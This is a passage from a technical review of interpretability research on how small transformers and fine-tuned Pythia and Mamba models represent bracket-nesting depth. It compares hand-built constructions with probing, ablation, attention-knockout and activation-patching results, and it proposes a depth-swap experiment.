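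score(i, j) = |qᵢ| · |kⱼ| · cos(angle between qᵢ and kⱼ)

Among openers at the same depth, the latest has the longest key and so the highest score, as the head requires. But because length multiplies the depth match instead of being added to it, a late key at the wrong depth can beat an earlier key at the right one. If the directions follow the hand-built arc for a maximum depth m of 10, an opener at depth 6 wins a query at depth 5 when its key is more than 1.4% longer than that of the true stack top. Yao and colleagues avoid this by giving the depth match a weight of 20m², which position can never outweigh.

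The length of the query vector, by contrast, multiplies all the scores at a position by the same factor, so a longer query sharpens the softmax without changing the order of the scores. Later positions have more candidates to choose between and longer queries. This fits Yao and colleagues' point that the factor softmax attention needs to imitate hard attention grows with the length of the string.

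The division by i in the first layer would make the uncorrected depth code shorter at later positions, so the growth in length must come from somewhere else, probably the position vectors.

### Why parity is cheap

The third singular direction separates odd depths from even ones. No hand-built network has a component for this, but the parity of the depth is free information. If the first i brackets contain b closers, they contain i − b openers, so

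depth(i) = (i − b) − b = i − 2b

Depth and position therefore differ by an even number and are always both odd or both even. A network can get the parity of the depth from its position vectors without counting a single bracket. (Counting the start token as a position swaps odd and even but changes nothing else.)

Networks can learn such a code. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained networks on strings of a's whose length must be even, and the learned position vectors were very similar to cos(nπ), which alternates between −1 and +1. These networks scored 100% at the training lengths and 0% on longer strings, for which they had no trained position vectors. With a standard fixed position code, accuracy at the training lengths was only 1.3%. The result may not carry over directly, because the researchers removed the residual connections in these tests to make the networks rely on attention. It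 does suggest that a parity component could be less prominent in bracket networks with fixed position codes.

Parity helps because the stack top always has the same depth, and so the same parity, as the position querying for it. If keys and queries contain a component of +b at even depths and −b at odd ones, it adds b² to the score when the parities agree and subtracts b² when they differ. This lowers the score of every opener whose depth differs from the correct one by an odd number. The nearest remaining competing depths are two levels away, and the arc separates these much better than adjacent depths. The table shows the gap between the correct depth's cosine and those of competing depths for m = 10.

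| True depth | Lead over the nearest depth one level away | Lead over the nearest depth two levels away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.035 |

For small angles, the lead grows with the square of the angle, so a single alternating number helps the network about as much as a far more precise depth code would.

The remaining errors should then be two levels off, and they usually are. Friedman and colleagues grouped the queries into 16 clusters and the keys into another 16, then compared the depths in each query cluster with those in the closest key cluster. Most pairs agreed on depth, but some could lead the network to confuse a depth with one two levels higher or lower. When the full network chose the wrong closing bracket on deeper strings, its second-layer head usually attended to a token two levels above or below the correct depth, at least for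 the shallower depths.

A second measurement is more ambiguous. On strings with unfamiliar structures, simplified versions of the network tend to attend to a position an even distance before the one the full network attends to. They could be attending to an opener at the wrong depth but the right parity, or to an older, already closed opener at the right depth, since any two positions at equal depth are an even distance apart. The depth-by-depth errors are therefore stronger evidence that parity shapes the mistakes.

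### How many dimensions the code needs

The plots show the prominent features of the keys and queries. Friedman and colleagues then tested whether those features are enough to preserve the network's predictions. They projected every key and query onto the first few singular vectors, ran the rest of the network as usual, and counted how often its predictions stayed the same.

The four-dimensional version matched nearly 100% of the full network's predictions on strings whose pattern of openers and closers had occurred in training. On strings with new patterns, its predictions often differed from the full network's, which were still almost perfect. The keys and queries that Yao and colleagues built by hand also have four dimensions: two for the arc, one for position and one that marks openers.

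The familiar patterns were an easy test because they were short. There are 132 ways to nest six pairs of brackets and about 9.7 million ways to nest fifteen, so only short patterns are likely to recur, and the longest string in the familiar set has 30 tokens. Short strings can't nest very deeply, and a coarse code is enough for a head that has to separate only a few depths. Friedman and colleagues therefore also tested new patterns of at most 32 tokens, and the gap remained. These strings are probably still longer and deeper on average than the familiar ones, since training is likely to have covered most of the very short patterns. The comparison shows that the four leading dimensions leave out something the network uses, but it doesn't separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty.

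The largest differences appear on deeper strings. Friedman and colleagues sampled strings from Dyck-(20, 20) that reach a depth of at least 10, the limit in training. The full network's long-distance accuracy on them is about 75%. This counts all long-distance closers in these strings, including those at familiar depths. Two simplified versions depart from the full network in opposite directions:

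| Version of the second-layer head | What changes | Result on deeper strings |
|---|---|---|
| Eight dimensions | Keys and queries keep only the first eight singular directions | Less accurate; performs poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the full network often succeeds |
| One-hot attention | All the weight goes to the highest-scoring position | Slightly more accurate, especially at greater depths |

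The eight-dimensional version shows that the network's code for depths 11 and 12 uses directions outside the first eight. The singular vectors come from training strings, which never go that deep, so directions that matter only at greater depths would rank low. Friedman and colleagues think including deeper strings in the calculation might narrow the gap. They also point out that some important features may account for little of the variation even when the data cover them.

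One-hot attention succeeds on some deeper strings where the full network fails, so the full network sometimes gives the correct opener the highest weight and still predicts the wrong bracket. Its softmax spreads too much of the remaining weight over other positions, whose bracket types interfere with the prediction. On every other test set, one-hot attention was a faithful substitute for the softmax.

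Crowding would explain both the 75% and the interference. Friedman and colleagues plotted the keys and queries of deeper strings and found the new depths about where one would expect from the pattern, but less clearly separated than the familiar ones. The hand-built arc crowds too if its formula continues past the maximum depth it was designed for. With m = 10, the step from depth 5 to 6 is 9.5 degrees, from 11 to 12 it is 5.2 degrees, and from 19 to 20 it is 1.6 degrees. The arc of Hayakawa and Sato also crowds at large depths, so we can't use this observation to distinguish the two arcs.

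Friedman and colleagues describe the depth code in the construction as orthogonal, with a perpendicular direction for every depth, but Yao and colleagues place the depths at different angles in a plane. Perpendicular directions for depths 0 to 10 would take eleven dimensions and make every pair of depths equally easy to confuse. The trained network confuses some depths more than others and uses only four dimensions on familiar patterns, which counts against a one-hot code. But it uses more than eight dimensions in all, so its code is not Yao and colleagues' compact arc either.

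### Ratios in counter networks

The construction's first step, the ratio of depth to position, is easiest to see in networks trained on counter languages. Bhattamishra and colleagues found it in the attention output on both Shuffle-2 and Shuffle-4. The value vectors also match the proof, since the coordinates for an opener and its closer have opposite signs and similar sizes.

Another counter language from the same study shows how a network can reach the same ratio with values other than those in the proof. The language consists of Boolean expressions with the operator written first, such as `∧ ~ 0 1`, and the counter records how many operands are still missing. An operator with r operands fills one place and opens r new ones, so the counter rises by r − 1. The proof therefore assigns the operator the value r − 1, which is 0 for one operand and 2 for three. In the trained network, the value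 for a three-operand operator was almost three times that for a one-operand operator, which suggests values proportional to r.

Both choices work, because averaging r − 1 instead of r over the prefix only lowers the result by 1, and a later step can correct for that constant. A test that searched the value vectors for the exact numbers in the proof would have reported a mismatch, even though the network computes the same quantity.

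These networks have no position vectors and deal with languages that need only counters, so we can't tell from them what the first layer computes for Dyck-(20, 10). Friedman and colleagues inferred from the attention pattern and the value vectors that this layer calculates depth, but they don't report how closely its output follows d/i.

### Why the final layer looks different

Depth is prominent in the second layer's keys and queries but not in the network's final vectors. In the network of Sharma and colleagues, the ten largest principal components of the final layer predicted depth with an R² of only 0.08 on in-distribution strings, −3.25 on longer ones and −1.88 on deeper ones.

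The two findings are compatible because the vectors come from different stages. Keys and queries are inputs to the second layer's attention, and the matrices that produce them can amplify depth and suppress everything else. The final vector comes after the head has retrieved the type of the stack top, and it is mainly used to select one of twenty closing brackets. Twenty points that are all the same distance apart span 19 dimensions, so the differences between types could fill the ten largest components, leaving depth in the smaller ones.

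Sharma and colleagues also used a different setup, with vectors of 64 numbers and 10,000 training strings, so the comparison is between different networks as well as different stages. Repeating the singular-vector analysis at both stages of one network would remove this uncertainty.

### Linearly separable states in theory

Whether a linear probe should succeed depends partly on what transformers can represent. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove by construction that, for grammars with a fixed number of levels and no recursion, a transformer can represent the hidden symbols so that weighted sums plus constants separate them. In each layer, attention gathers the symbols that belong to one unit, and the MLP looks up the symbol one level higher and writes it into a new coordinate.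 The residual stream preserves the lower levels.

The result is an existence proof, and its network differs from bracket transformers. Attention depends only on position, so nothing in the network corresponds to matching depths. Each possible tree shape gets its own head and coordinates. In a bracket grammar that follows the nesting, every pattern of openers and closers is a different shape, so strings of thirty brackets would require millions of heads. Nandakumar and colleagues do not train any networks and leave open how training packs such states into shared directions. The arc of Yao and colleagues already encodes depth in a linearly readable form in a much smaller network.

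### Scoring the predictions

Yao and colleagues' design that cancels matched pairs is ruled out for these networks because it needs m + 1 layers (eleven for Dyck-(20, 10)) and attends to later positions. The table therefore compares the trained networks with their two-layer design.

| Prediction | Evidence from trained networks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer attention is even over the prefix | Even on Shuffle-2; broad on Dyck-(20, 10), with extra weight on the start token | Partly matched |
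| Value vectors record only whether a bracket opens or closes | Openers and closers have opposite values, but on Dyck-(20, 10) the vectors also contain type and position | Partly matched |
| First-layer attention outputs the ratio d/i | Correlation of about 0.99 on Shuffle-2 and Shuffle-4; no measurement on Dyck-(20, 10) | Matched for counters, untested for typed brackets |
| Depth becomes a direction | The direction of second-layer keys and queries follows depth | Matched |
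| The depth code takes two numbers | Parity adds a component, and eight dimensions of keys and queries are too few for depths 11 and 12 | Partly matched |
| Errors fall on neighbouring depths | Errors fall on nearby depths, but typically two levels away | Partly matched |
| Depths 0 and 1 are the hardest to separate | Depths above 10 crowd together; no ranking of the depths seen in training | Untested |
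| The second layer attends to the latest opener at the current depth | Its attention goes to the stack top | Matched |
| The score adds a separate term for position | Later keys do score higher, but through their length | Partly matched |
| Keys distinguish openers from closers | The head picks openers, but the plots of its keys show only depth and position | Untested |
| A linear probe reads depth after the first MLP, and before it only if the vector contains 1/i | Probes on Dyck-(20, 10) used the final layer | Untested |

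A short experiment could fill most of the gaps in the last rows. A researcher would save the first layer's vectors before and after the MLP and fit the same linear depth classifier to both. Refitting with 1/i added to the earlier vectors would show whether the classifier had lacked only the reciprocal. If the classifier still improved only after the MLP, the first attention layer would have to be computing something other than the ratio.

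## Does the model use what the probes read?

A probe can read a variable that plays no part in the network's predictions. To test whether the predictions depend on it, researchers change the vector the probe reads while the network is running and measure the effect on the output. Two 2026 studies did this with bracket transformers, and their results on depth seem to conflict. Singh removed one direction from the vectors of counter networks, and the share of strings with perfect predictions fell to nearly zero. Sharma and colleagues removed depth and tree distance from networks trained on typed brackets, and accuracy barely changed. Both studies edited the last vector before the output layer. The results are compatible once we account for what that layer needs from the vector and which predictions each study scored.

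### Removing a direction from a counter network

Singh's one-layer networks predict the full set of legal next tokens, and a linear classifier reads each bracket type's depth from the final vector h. The classifier has one row of weights per depth, so it responds to several directions at once. Singh keeps only the top singular direction w, a vector of length 1 along which a step of fixed size changes the classifier's scores the most, and subtracts that component from h:

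h' = h − α(w·h)w

With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), setting α to 1 gives (0, 4) and setting it to 0.5 gives (1.5, 4). Singh raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 and passed h' through the output layer. One score counts positions where the predicted set is exactly right, and the other counts strings with no errors.

As α rose, accuracy per position dropped and accuracy per string fell to near zero. Removing random directions instead had no effect. Singh concludes that the stack representation is causally necessary for the network's predictions.

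Scoring whole strings makes the damage look larger than it is at any one position. A network that was right at 85% of positions, with independent errors, would get fewer than one in a hundred 30-token strings entirely right. The collapse also has a more basic cause, related to what the output layer computes.

### What the output layer needs from a counter

The output layer gives the closer of type i the score sᵢ = uᵢ·h + bᵢ and predicts that it is legal if the score is positive. This should happen exactly when the counter for type i is above zero, so the row uᵢ only has to separate zero from every other depth. After ablation with α = 1, the score becomes

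sᵢ' = sᵢ − (w·h)(uᵢ·w)

If w points in the same direction as uᵢ, only the constant bᵢ is left, so the network classifies the type-i closer as legal at every position or illegal at every position. Every string that contains a bracket of type i therefore fails, because the counter is zero at the start token and above zero after the first opener of that type. A string can pass only if it contains no bracket of type i and the network always classifies the closer as illegal.

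Losing a single yes-or-no fact is thus enough to bring the score per string close to zero. Suppose a network stored only a flag that is 1 when a bracket of type i is open and 0 otherwise. A depth classifier would pick up the flag, since it separates depth 0 from the rest, and removing the flag would cause the same collapse. The experiment shows that the output layer uses whether the depth is zero. It can't show that anything uses the difference between depths 2 and 7, even though probes can read much of that difference from the same vector.

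The random directions are also a weak control. On average, a random direction in 64 dimensions carries one sixty-fourth of a vector's squared length, and a direction that separates depths probably carries much more. In a similar experiment, Jiang drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 along which the vectors varied about as much as along the probe's direction. Those directions did almost no damage either, so Singh's result would probably hold under this stricter control.

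### Removing subspaces from a typed-bracket network

Sharma and colleagues remove several directions at a time. They take r perpendicular directions from a probe, put them in the columns of a matrix U, and subtract everything in the subspace that these directions span:

h' = h − αUUᵀh

They applied this edit in the last layer, where they had fitted their probes, and compared it with removing random subspaces of the same size (rank r). Removing depth had a negligible effect on accuracy at α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5. For tree distance, they tried six ranks in networks with 64 numbers per position. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the change in accuracy, with 1 being perfect accuracy.

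| Rank | Distance subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.000 ± 0.000 | −0.197 ± 0.169 |
| 4 | −0.006 ± 0.017 | −0.301 ± 0.185 |
| 8 | −0.015 ± 0.028 | −0.485 ± 0.258 |
| 16 | −0.316 ± 0.447 | −0.625 ± 0.262 |
| 32 | −0.458 ± 0.458 | −0.751 ± 0.220 |
| 64 | −0.931 ± 0.024 | −0.959 ± 0.018 |

The last row is a check on the method, because removing all 64 dimensions sets the vector to zero whichever directions one removes first. On the four harder languages, removing the distance subspace, presumably at a low rank, changed accuracy by 0.000 at every strength.

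The averages at ranks 16 and 32 combine repetitions that lost much of their accuracy with others that lost little. At rank 16, the standard deviation is about what it would be if a third of the repetitions lost all their accuracy and the rest lost none. The distance probe can read at most 32 directions, because its matrix maps each vector to 32 numbers. Removing everything the probe reads therefore lowers accuracy considerably on average, though less than removing 32 random directions does.

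Sharma and colleagues conclude that the distance information can be decoded but does not drive the predictions. This is certainly true of the output layer, but the structure of a transformer already guarantees it. Tree distance relates two positions, and only attention compares positions. After the last attention step, the network computes each prediction from one vector. If the network used tree distance at all, it would have done so before the point where the experiment removed it.

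### Whether long-distance accuracy can register lost depth

The null result for depth has a similar explanation in how accuracy is scored. Long-distance accuracy counts only closers with a gap of at least ten positions from their openers. An opener at the maximum depth m has to close immediately, so its closer never counts. The depth just before a counted closer equals the depth of its opener, because everything between them is balanced, so it is always between 1 and m − 1.

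At all of these depths, the correct prediction depends only on the type of the item on top of the stack. A network whose final vector contains no information about depth could therefore still score 100% on this measure.

Depth does affect the ideal prediction at depths 0 and m. Under the fair-coin generator, about one position in ten is at one of these two depths. Measuring how much probability the network gives to openers at depth m, or to closers at depth 0, would show whether removing the depth direction harmed its predictions. Singh's score covers such positions because it includes every position where a counter is zero.

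| | Singh | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Shuffle-2, 4, 6 and 8 | Dyck-(20, 10) and four harder variants |
| Layers | One | Two |
| Vector edited | Last layer's output | Last layer's output |
| What the output layer needs to know about depth | Whether each counter is zero | Whether depth is 0, m or in between |
| Predictions scored | All positions of a string | Closers at least ten positions after their opener |
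| Can the score register the loss? | Yes | No |
| Effect of removing depth | Accuracy per string near zero | Negligible |

Neither experiment interferes with depth at a point where the hand-built networks use it to find a bracket.

### Why random subspaces do so much damage

In Sharma and colleagues' work, removing two random directions out of 64 lowered accuracy by about 20 points, whereas removing random directions had no effect in Singh's networks. Part of the gap may arise because choosing among twenty closing brackets is easier to disrupt than deciding whether one score is positive. The ablation formula may account for more of it.

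The formula sets a component to zero, which removes its average over all positions as well as its variation. Suppose all final vectors share a large constant part. Training balances the scores of the twenty closers with that part present, so removing a random subspace that contains some of it shifts each closer's score by a different fixed amount, and one wrong type may then score highest at every position. The distance probe is unlikely to pick up the constant part, because it is trained on differences hᵢ − hⱼ, in which any shared part cancels. Removing the probe's subspace could then do less damage than removing a random one for a reason unrelated to tree distance.

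This is an inference from the formula. One way to test it is to set each removed subspace to its average value instead of zero, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) do with the components they remove in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. If removing random subspaces this way still causes a 20-point drop at rank 2, the constant part isn't the cause.

### Removing a direction does not remove the variable

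Both studies also assume that the edit removed the variable. Jiang tested this assumption by fitting a new probe to the edited vectors. In a four-layer transformer trained on Dyck-2, removing the depth probe's direction from the first layer's output reduced the network's task accuracy by close to a third. The new probe still read depth with an accuracy of 1.000, the same as before the edit.

Removing the direction a probe reads doesn't necessarily remove the information from the network. Suppose a network stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. Whether the network fails depends on which number its later layers use. Its accuracy can therefore drop sharply while the information is still present, or stay the same while the network still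 depends on that information.

The output layer's weights stay fixed during the test, so it can't switch to another copy of the depth. The sharp collapse could therefore occur even if the model had alternative encodings that could compensate for the loss, which Singh suggests it lacks. Fitting a new probe to h' would show whether it has one. The same check would show whether tree distance was still readable after Sharma and colleagues removed two directions without hurting performance.

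Jiang's alternative is to keep going. The procedure fits a probe, removes its direction, fits a new probe to what remains, and repeats. The researcher then removes all the collected directions from the running network and compares the damage with that of a random subspace of the same size. The score is the relative drop:

relative drop = (original accuracy − accuracy after removal) / (original accuracy − chance)

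Removing 32 of the 128 dimensions from the first layer's output in this way gave a relative drop of 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random subspaces. Removing 100 dimensions raised the drop to 0.93, but random subspaces of that size gave 0.59, so the comparison at 32 is more useful. Even after this larger removal, a new probe read the depth correctly 31% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing among the eleven depths.

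These edits come after the first of four layers, so they test whether later computation depends on the removed directions. But Jiang trained these networks to output the depth itself, so they need the full count at the output, which a network trained to predict the next bracket does not. The finding that depth is necessary therefore might not hold for next-token networks, though the erasure procedure would still apply to them.

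### Depth in the second layer's queries and keys

The two-layer network that Yao and colleagues built by hand uses depth in the second layer's attention, where the query at one position matches openers at the same depth. Sharma and colleagues ran one experiment that intervenes at this step. They multiply the probe's directions by the matrices that produce queries and keys, remove the resulting directions from both, and recompute the attention weights.

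The attention weight on the stack top started at about 0.98 or higher and fell by 0.78, 0.82 and 0.89 when the researchers removed subspaces of 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. Removing the directions from only the queries or only the keys also caused large drops. Keeping only these directions did harm too, so the researchers describe them as necessary but not sufficient for routing attention.

This is the best published evidence that attention in a typed-bracket network depends on what a probe reads, but three features of the experiment make it hard to interpret as a result about depth.

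Sharma and colleagues compare the drops with the weak effects of editing the final vector, but not with the effects of removing random directions from the queries and keys. In their other experiment, intervening on random rank-8 subspaces lowered accuracy by 0.485, so without that control, the drops from editing attention could partly reflect how fragile the vectors are.

They also fitted the probes to the second layer's output, while the queries and keys come from the first layer's output. The two outputs may share directions because the residual stream carries information forward. But the second layer adds the retrieved bracket type and rescales the vectors before they reach the probe. Fitting the probes to the first layer's output would avoid this mismatch.

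Finally, the subspace probably comes from the distance probe rather than a depth probe, because it has 8 to 32 dimensions and ridge regression for depth yields a single direction.

The size of the drop also suggests that the edit removed more than depth. In the hand-built network, a second layer without depth information would still give more weight to openers than closers and to later positions than earlier ones, so it would attend to the latest opener. At the positions just before closers, which the measure seems to cover, the latest opener is the stack top for the roughly 55% of pairs that close immediately. Losing depth alone should leave an average weight of around 0.55 on the stack top, but after the edit only 0.1 to 0.2 remains. The removed directions may also have carried information that distinguishes openers from closers, or the edit may have spread attention over too many positions.

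A network trained on Python code provides a clearer case of attention that reads a depth count. Gao and colleagues force most of its weights to zero during training so that they can trace individual connections. One attention head averages a signal for opening square brackets over the preceding text. A later head uses this average in its query and adds to the score of `]]` only if the average is large enough, which distinguishes a nested list from a flat one. The later head doesn't use the count to search for an opener at a particular depth.

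### Blocking attention to the stack top

Attention knockout prevents one position from attending to another without editing the vectors. For each query, Sharma and colleagues set the attention score of the true stack top to minus infinity before the softmax, so its weight became zero. This lowered long-distance accuracy by 0.967, while blocking a random position lowered it by 0.014. If the random choices could include the true stack top, they would have selected it about 1.3% of the time, which would explain nearly all of the 0.014 drop.

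On the four harder languages, the accuracy that remains is close to what random guessing among the k closers would give.

| Language | Accuracy before | Change | Accuracy left | Guessing (1/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20, 18) | 0.9999 | −0.954 | 0.046 | 0.050 |
| Dyck-(30, 14) | 0.9981 | −0.965 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Dyck-(40, 10) | 0.9993 | −0.977 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| Dyck-(40, 18) | 0.9986 | −0.972 | 0.027 | 0.025 |

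The hand-built network would behave the same way. After `( [ ] { ( )`, its second layer attends to the `{` at position 4. With that position blocked, the `[` at position 2 has the next highest score, and the network would confidently predict `]`. The opener it attends to instead has a random type, which matches the correct one with probability 1/k.

After the knockout, the networks are far less accurate than guessing among the types that are still open, which would be right about 31% of the time on Dyck-(20, 10). All the type information that reaches the prediction evidently passes through this one connection. This result applies to networks that retrieve the bracket in the second layer. The network from one additional training run retrieved it in the first layer instead.

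The knockout shows that the network needs what it fetches from the stack top, but not how the head finds that position, since the mask acts on the attention scores after the queries and keys have produced them. A head that matches depths and a head that works in some other way would fail equally badly if the bracket they attend to were masked.

### The type after retrieval

Sharma and colleagues also removed from the residual stream the stack-top direction that their logistic probe had found. This had a much smaller effect than the knockout. They take this to mean that the network uses the stack top in the attention pattern and not in the residual stream. But once the head has fetched the opener's type, the residual stream must carry it to the output layer.

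That reading can't be literally right, because attention can influence the output only by adding to the residual stream. A better explanation is that one direction can't encode twenty types. Suppose the vectors for the twenty types are equally far apart, which takes 19 dimensions, and the output matrix has a matching row for each type. Removing the direction that belongs to one type moves that type's vector to the centre, where no closing bracket scores higher than the others. The other nineteen vectors hardly change, so the network still classifies those types correctly, and accuracy would fall by about one twentieth. Testing whether the residual stream carries the type would require removing all 19 dimensions.

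Activation patching supports this explanation. Sharma and colleagues reused the kind of altered string from their stack-top probe test, in which one opener has the wrong type and the network misses its closer. They copied the residual vector from the run on the clean string into the run on the altered one, one position at a time. They did this at five points in the network, after the embedding and after the attention and MLP of each layer. The score is the fraction of the difference between the clean and altered outputs that the copy removes.

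Copying the clean vector after second-layer attention, at the position that predicts the closer, restored 100% of the difference. Sharma and colleagues call this an architectural identity. Only the MLP and the output matrix remain after that point, and both work on one position at a time, so the clean vector must produce the clean output. A network that worked in a different way would also score 100%. Jiang treats the same result at a network's final block as a sanity check on the procedure.

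The low scores at the earlier points are more informative. If the first layer had already brought the opener's type to this position, copying the clean vector before second-layer attention would have restored at least part of the output. It restored almost nothing, so the type must arrive through second-layer attention, consistent with the knockout result. This form of patching can't test whether the model uses depth, because changing an opener's type leaves the depth the same at every position.

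### The missing experiment

To show that the second layer uses depth, a researcher would have to change the depth encoded at a position before that layer's attention runs and check whether the head then attends to the opener at the new depth. No published study of a bracket transformer seems to have done this. Changing the depth is more informative than removing it, because removal can damage the vector and cause errors for many reasons, whereas a head that shifts to the predicted opener probably does so because it uses depth.

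There is already some reason to expect it to move. An opener's key depends only on the tokens up to that opener, so the key can't record whether a later closer has matched the opener. The query therefore has to supply information that separates the stack top from openers that have already been matched. Depth would be enough, but other quantities, such as the position of the stack top, might also work.

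Two strings are enough to illustrate the test:

- Recipient: `( [ { [ ] [ ]`, where the depth is 3 and `}` is the legal closer.
- Donor: `[ ] [ ] [ [ ]`, where the depth is 1 and `]` is the legal closer.

The donor and recipient both have seven tokens and end with `[ ]`. The researcher runs the model on the donor and saves the vector at position 7 after the first layer. The researcher then runs the model on the recipient, replaces its vector at the same position and layer with the saved one, and lets the second layer continue. The second layer's query now comes from a donor position at depth 1, but it can find only the recipient's openers.

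The table gives the scores that the second layer of the hand-built network would assign to each position of the recipient, for a maximum depth m of 4 and a string length n of 10.

| Position | Token | Depth | Score with the original vector | Score with the donor's vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 268.4 | **322.1** |
| 2 | `[` | 2 | 305.8 | 310.9 |
| 3 | `{` | 3 | **322.3** | 268.6 |
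| 4 | `[` | 4 | 306.0 | 198.9 |
| 5 | `]` | 3 | 320.5 | 266.8 |
| 6 | `[` | 4 | 306.2 | 199.1 |
| 7 | `]` | 3, then 1 | 320.7 | 320.7 |

The head should move from position 3 to position 1 and fetch the type "round". The network would then predict `)`, the wrong closer for both strings, and this prediction would be hard to explain without depth matching. If the network used the type information already in the donor's vector, it would predict `]`. If the query held the position of the stack top instead of its depth, the head would go to position 5, where the donor has its stack top and the recipient has a closer.

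The two strings should have the same length so that the old and new depths have the same parity. The keys and queries that Friedman and colleagues examined have a parity component, so an edit that changed depth by one level could give the head contradictory information.

Copying the whole vector would show that something in it steers the head by depth. The researcher could then copy only the part of the donor's vector that lies in the probe's directions, to test whether those directions do the steering. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) uses this design on a transformer that processes images, where depth means distance from the camera. For 20 pairs of images, it replaces only the component along the depth probe's direction, one of 768, and measures how far the readings of probes in later layers follow the change. In a bracket network, the attention weights and the predicted closer would be better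 measures than another probe, since they show what the network does with the new value.

Swapping one direction is probably not enough for brackets. The hand-built arc needs two, the parity component adds another, and Jiang's results suggest that depth can remain encoded in many directions. The researcher should therefore gradually increase the number of swapped directions, fit them to the first layer's output, and run the same swap with random directions as a control. A new probe fitted to the edited vectors would show whether the old depth was still readable alongside the new one.

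The test also has to locate the right opener in each string, because its position varies. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) deals with the same problem in transformers trained on short programs. Its experiments swap vectors between runs at positions chosen separately for each program, such as the lines that lead to the correct answer, then repeat the swap for single attention heads to find which ones move the information.

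Counter networks need a different version of the editing experiment. Singh lists editing the vectors in the middle of the network as future work. In a one-layer network, that edit belongs between attention and the MLP. Changing a counter from 5 to 2 should leave the prediction unchanged, while changing it from 2 to 0 should make the network predict that the closer is illegal. If changing 5 to 2 alters the prediction, the network is using more of the count than the task requires.

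## Do the findings hold in larger models and in natural language?

Most of the networks discussed so far have one to four layers and learn only from bracket strings. Pretrained language models are much larger and have learned from text in which nesting comes with many other clues. To test whether the findings carry over, Jiang fine-tuned pretrained models on bracket strings. Sharma and colleagues kept their small network and trained it on English-like sentences instead.

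### Fine-tuning pretrained models

Jiang used Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, openly available transformers with 12 and 24 layers, and Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers and no attention. Mamba updates a running memory as it reads, much as a recurrent network does. Jiang gave each model new token vectors and a new output layer, then fine-tuned it four times with different random seeds. At every position, the models had to output the answer to one of three tasks:

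- **Parity:** whether the number of 1s so far in a string of 0s and 1s is odd.
- **S₃:** the current order of three objects, when each token either swaps two of them or rotates all three. The six possible orders form the permutation group S₃, and the sequence of the moves matters.
- **Dyck-2:** the current nesting depth, from 0 to 10.

Attention can compute depth by averaging over the prefix, but parity is not a weighted sum of counts. Accordingly, in four-layer transformers trained from scratch, a linear probe read depth almost perfectly after the first layer, but parity only after the fourth. Among the pretrained models, depth on Dyck-2 was readable within Pythia's first few layers but built up gradually in Mamba.

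The first version of the paper, *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models*, made this dependence on the task its main result. Jiang later wrote down predictions for three new tasks before training on them. None of the predictions held for both transformers and Mamba, and Jiang dropped the general rule.

To test what the models depend on, Jiang fitted a probe to the residual stream after each layer and removed the probe's direction from the same vector. The table gives the share of above-chance accuracy that the models lost, with the standard deviation over four runs.

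| Model | Task | Layer with best probe | Probe accuracy | Loss at that layer | Layer with largest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Dyck-2 | 12 | 98.8% | 18.6% ± 3.9 | 8 | 30.2% ± 19.0 |
| Pythia-410M | Dyck-2 | 23 | 98.8% | 3.8% ± 4.5 | 10 | 21.2% ± 23.0 |
| Mamba-130M | Dyck-2 | 24 | 99.0% | 0.7% ± 0.6 | 20 | 46.3% ± 19.9 |
| Pythia-160M | Parity | 12 | 97.4% | 3.6% ± 6.4 | 12 | 3.6% ± 6.4 |
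| Mamba-130M | Parity | 24 | 97.9% | 0.02% ± 0.02 | none clearly above random | – |
| Pythia-160M | S₃ | 12 | 63.0% | 1.7% ± 0.6 | 12 | 1.7% ± 0.6 |
| Mamba-130M | S₃ | 24 | 78.7% | 0.06% ± 0.03 | none clearly above random | – |

These figures replace more dramatic ones in the first version, which reported that ablation at the seventh and eighth layers of Pythia-160M cut Dyck accuracy by about 81% and that no single probe direction broke Mamba on any task. Jiang traces the Mamba result to an error in the method. A Mamba layer returns its own output separately from the residual stream entering it, and the first version fitted the probe to one vector but edited another. When both steps use the same vector, editing the 20th layer removes almost half of Mamba's above-chance accuracy on Dyck-2.

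### Choosing a layer by probe accuracy

In Mamba, the probe reads depth best at the last layer, but editing there causes a loss of only 0.7%, while the same edit four layers earlier causes a loss of 46%. A researcher who edited only the last layer might conclude that the model does not use the probe's direction. The evidence is weaker for Pythia-160M, because the losses at the two layers are closer together and vary widely between runs. The largest loss is also the highest of twelve noisy averages, so it is likely to be an overestimate.

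The best layer for probing is hard to identify partly because probe accuracy barely changes over many layers. Pythia-160M is near its ceiling on Dyck-2 from the seventh layer onwards, so tiny differences decide which layer comes out best. Jiang therefore recommends naming the shallowest layer within half a percentage point of the maximum. This rule gives a layer between the seventh and the 11th in Pythia-160M, depending on the run, and between the 21st and the 24th in Mamba. The most fragile layer is the eighth in Pythia-160M, which is within that range, and the 20th in Mamba, which is just before it. A single direction thus seems to matter most around the layer where depth first becomes fully readable.

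Later layers may spread depth over more directions, because the output layer has to separate eleven depths, which can take up to ten directions. Removing one of ten would then do little harm. Jiang didn't test this explanation.

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) has the same saturation problem. It uses linear probes to justify analysing the middle layer of three code models. A probe for the programming language scored near its maximum at almost every layer, so the paper bases its choice on a probe for semantic tags, which performs best about halfway through the layers in two of the models. This is a reasonable way to choose which layer's vectors to describe, but it can't show which layers the predictions depend on.

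Activation patching in Mamba shows another limit of single-direction ablation. Jiang paired strings whose correct answers differ at a middle position and copied the vector at that position from one run into the other. Copying it after the 23rd layer restored 97.5% of the difference in the correct answer's score on parity and 98.4% on Dyck-2. Only one layer remains after this point, so the result shows that the answer is nearly complete by then, but doesn't show where the model computed it.

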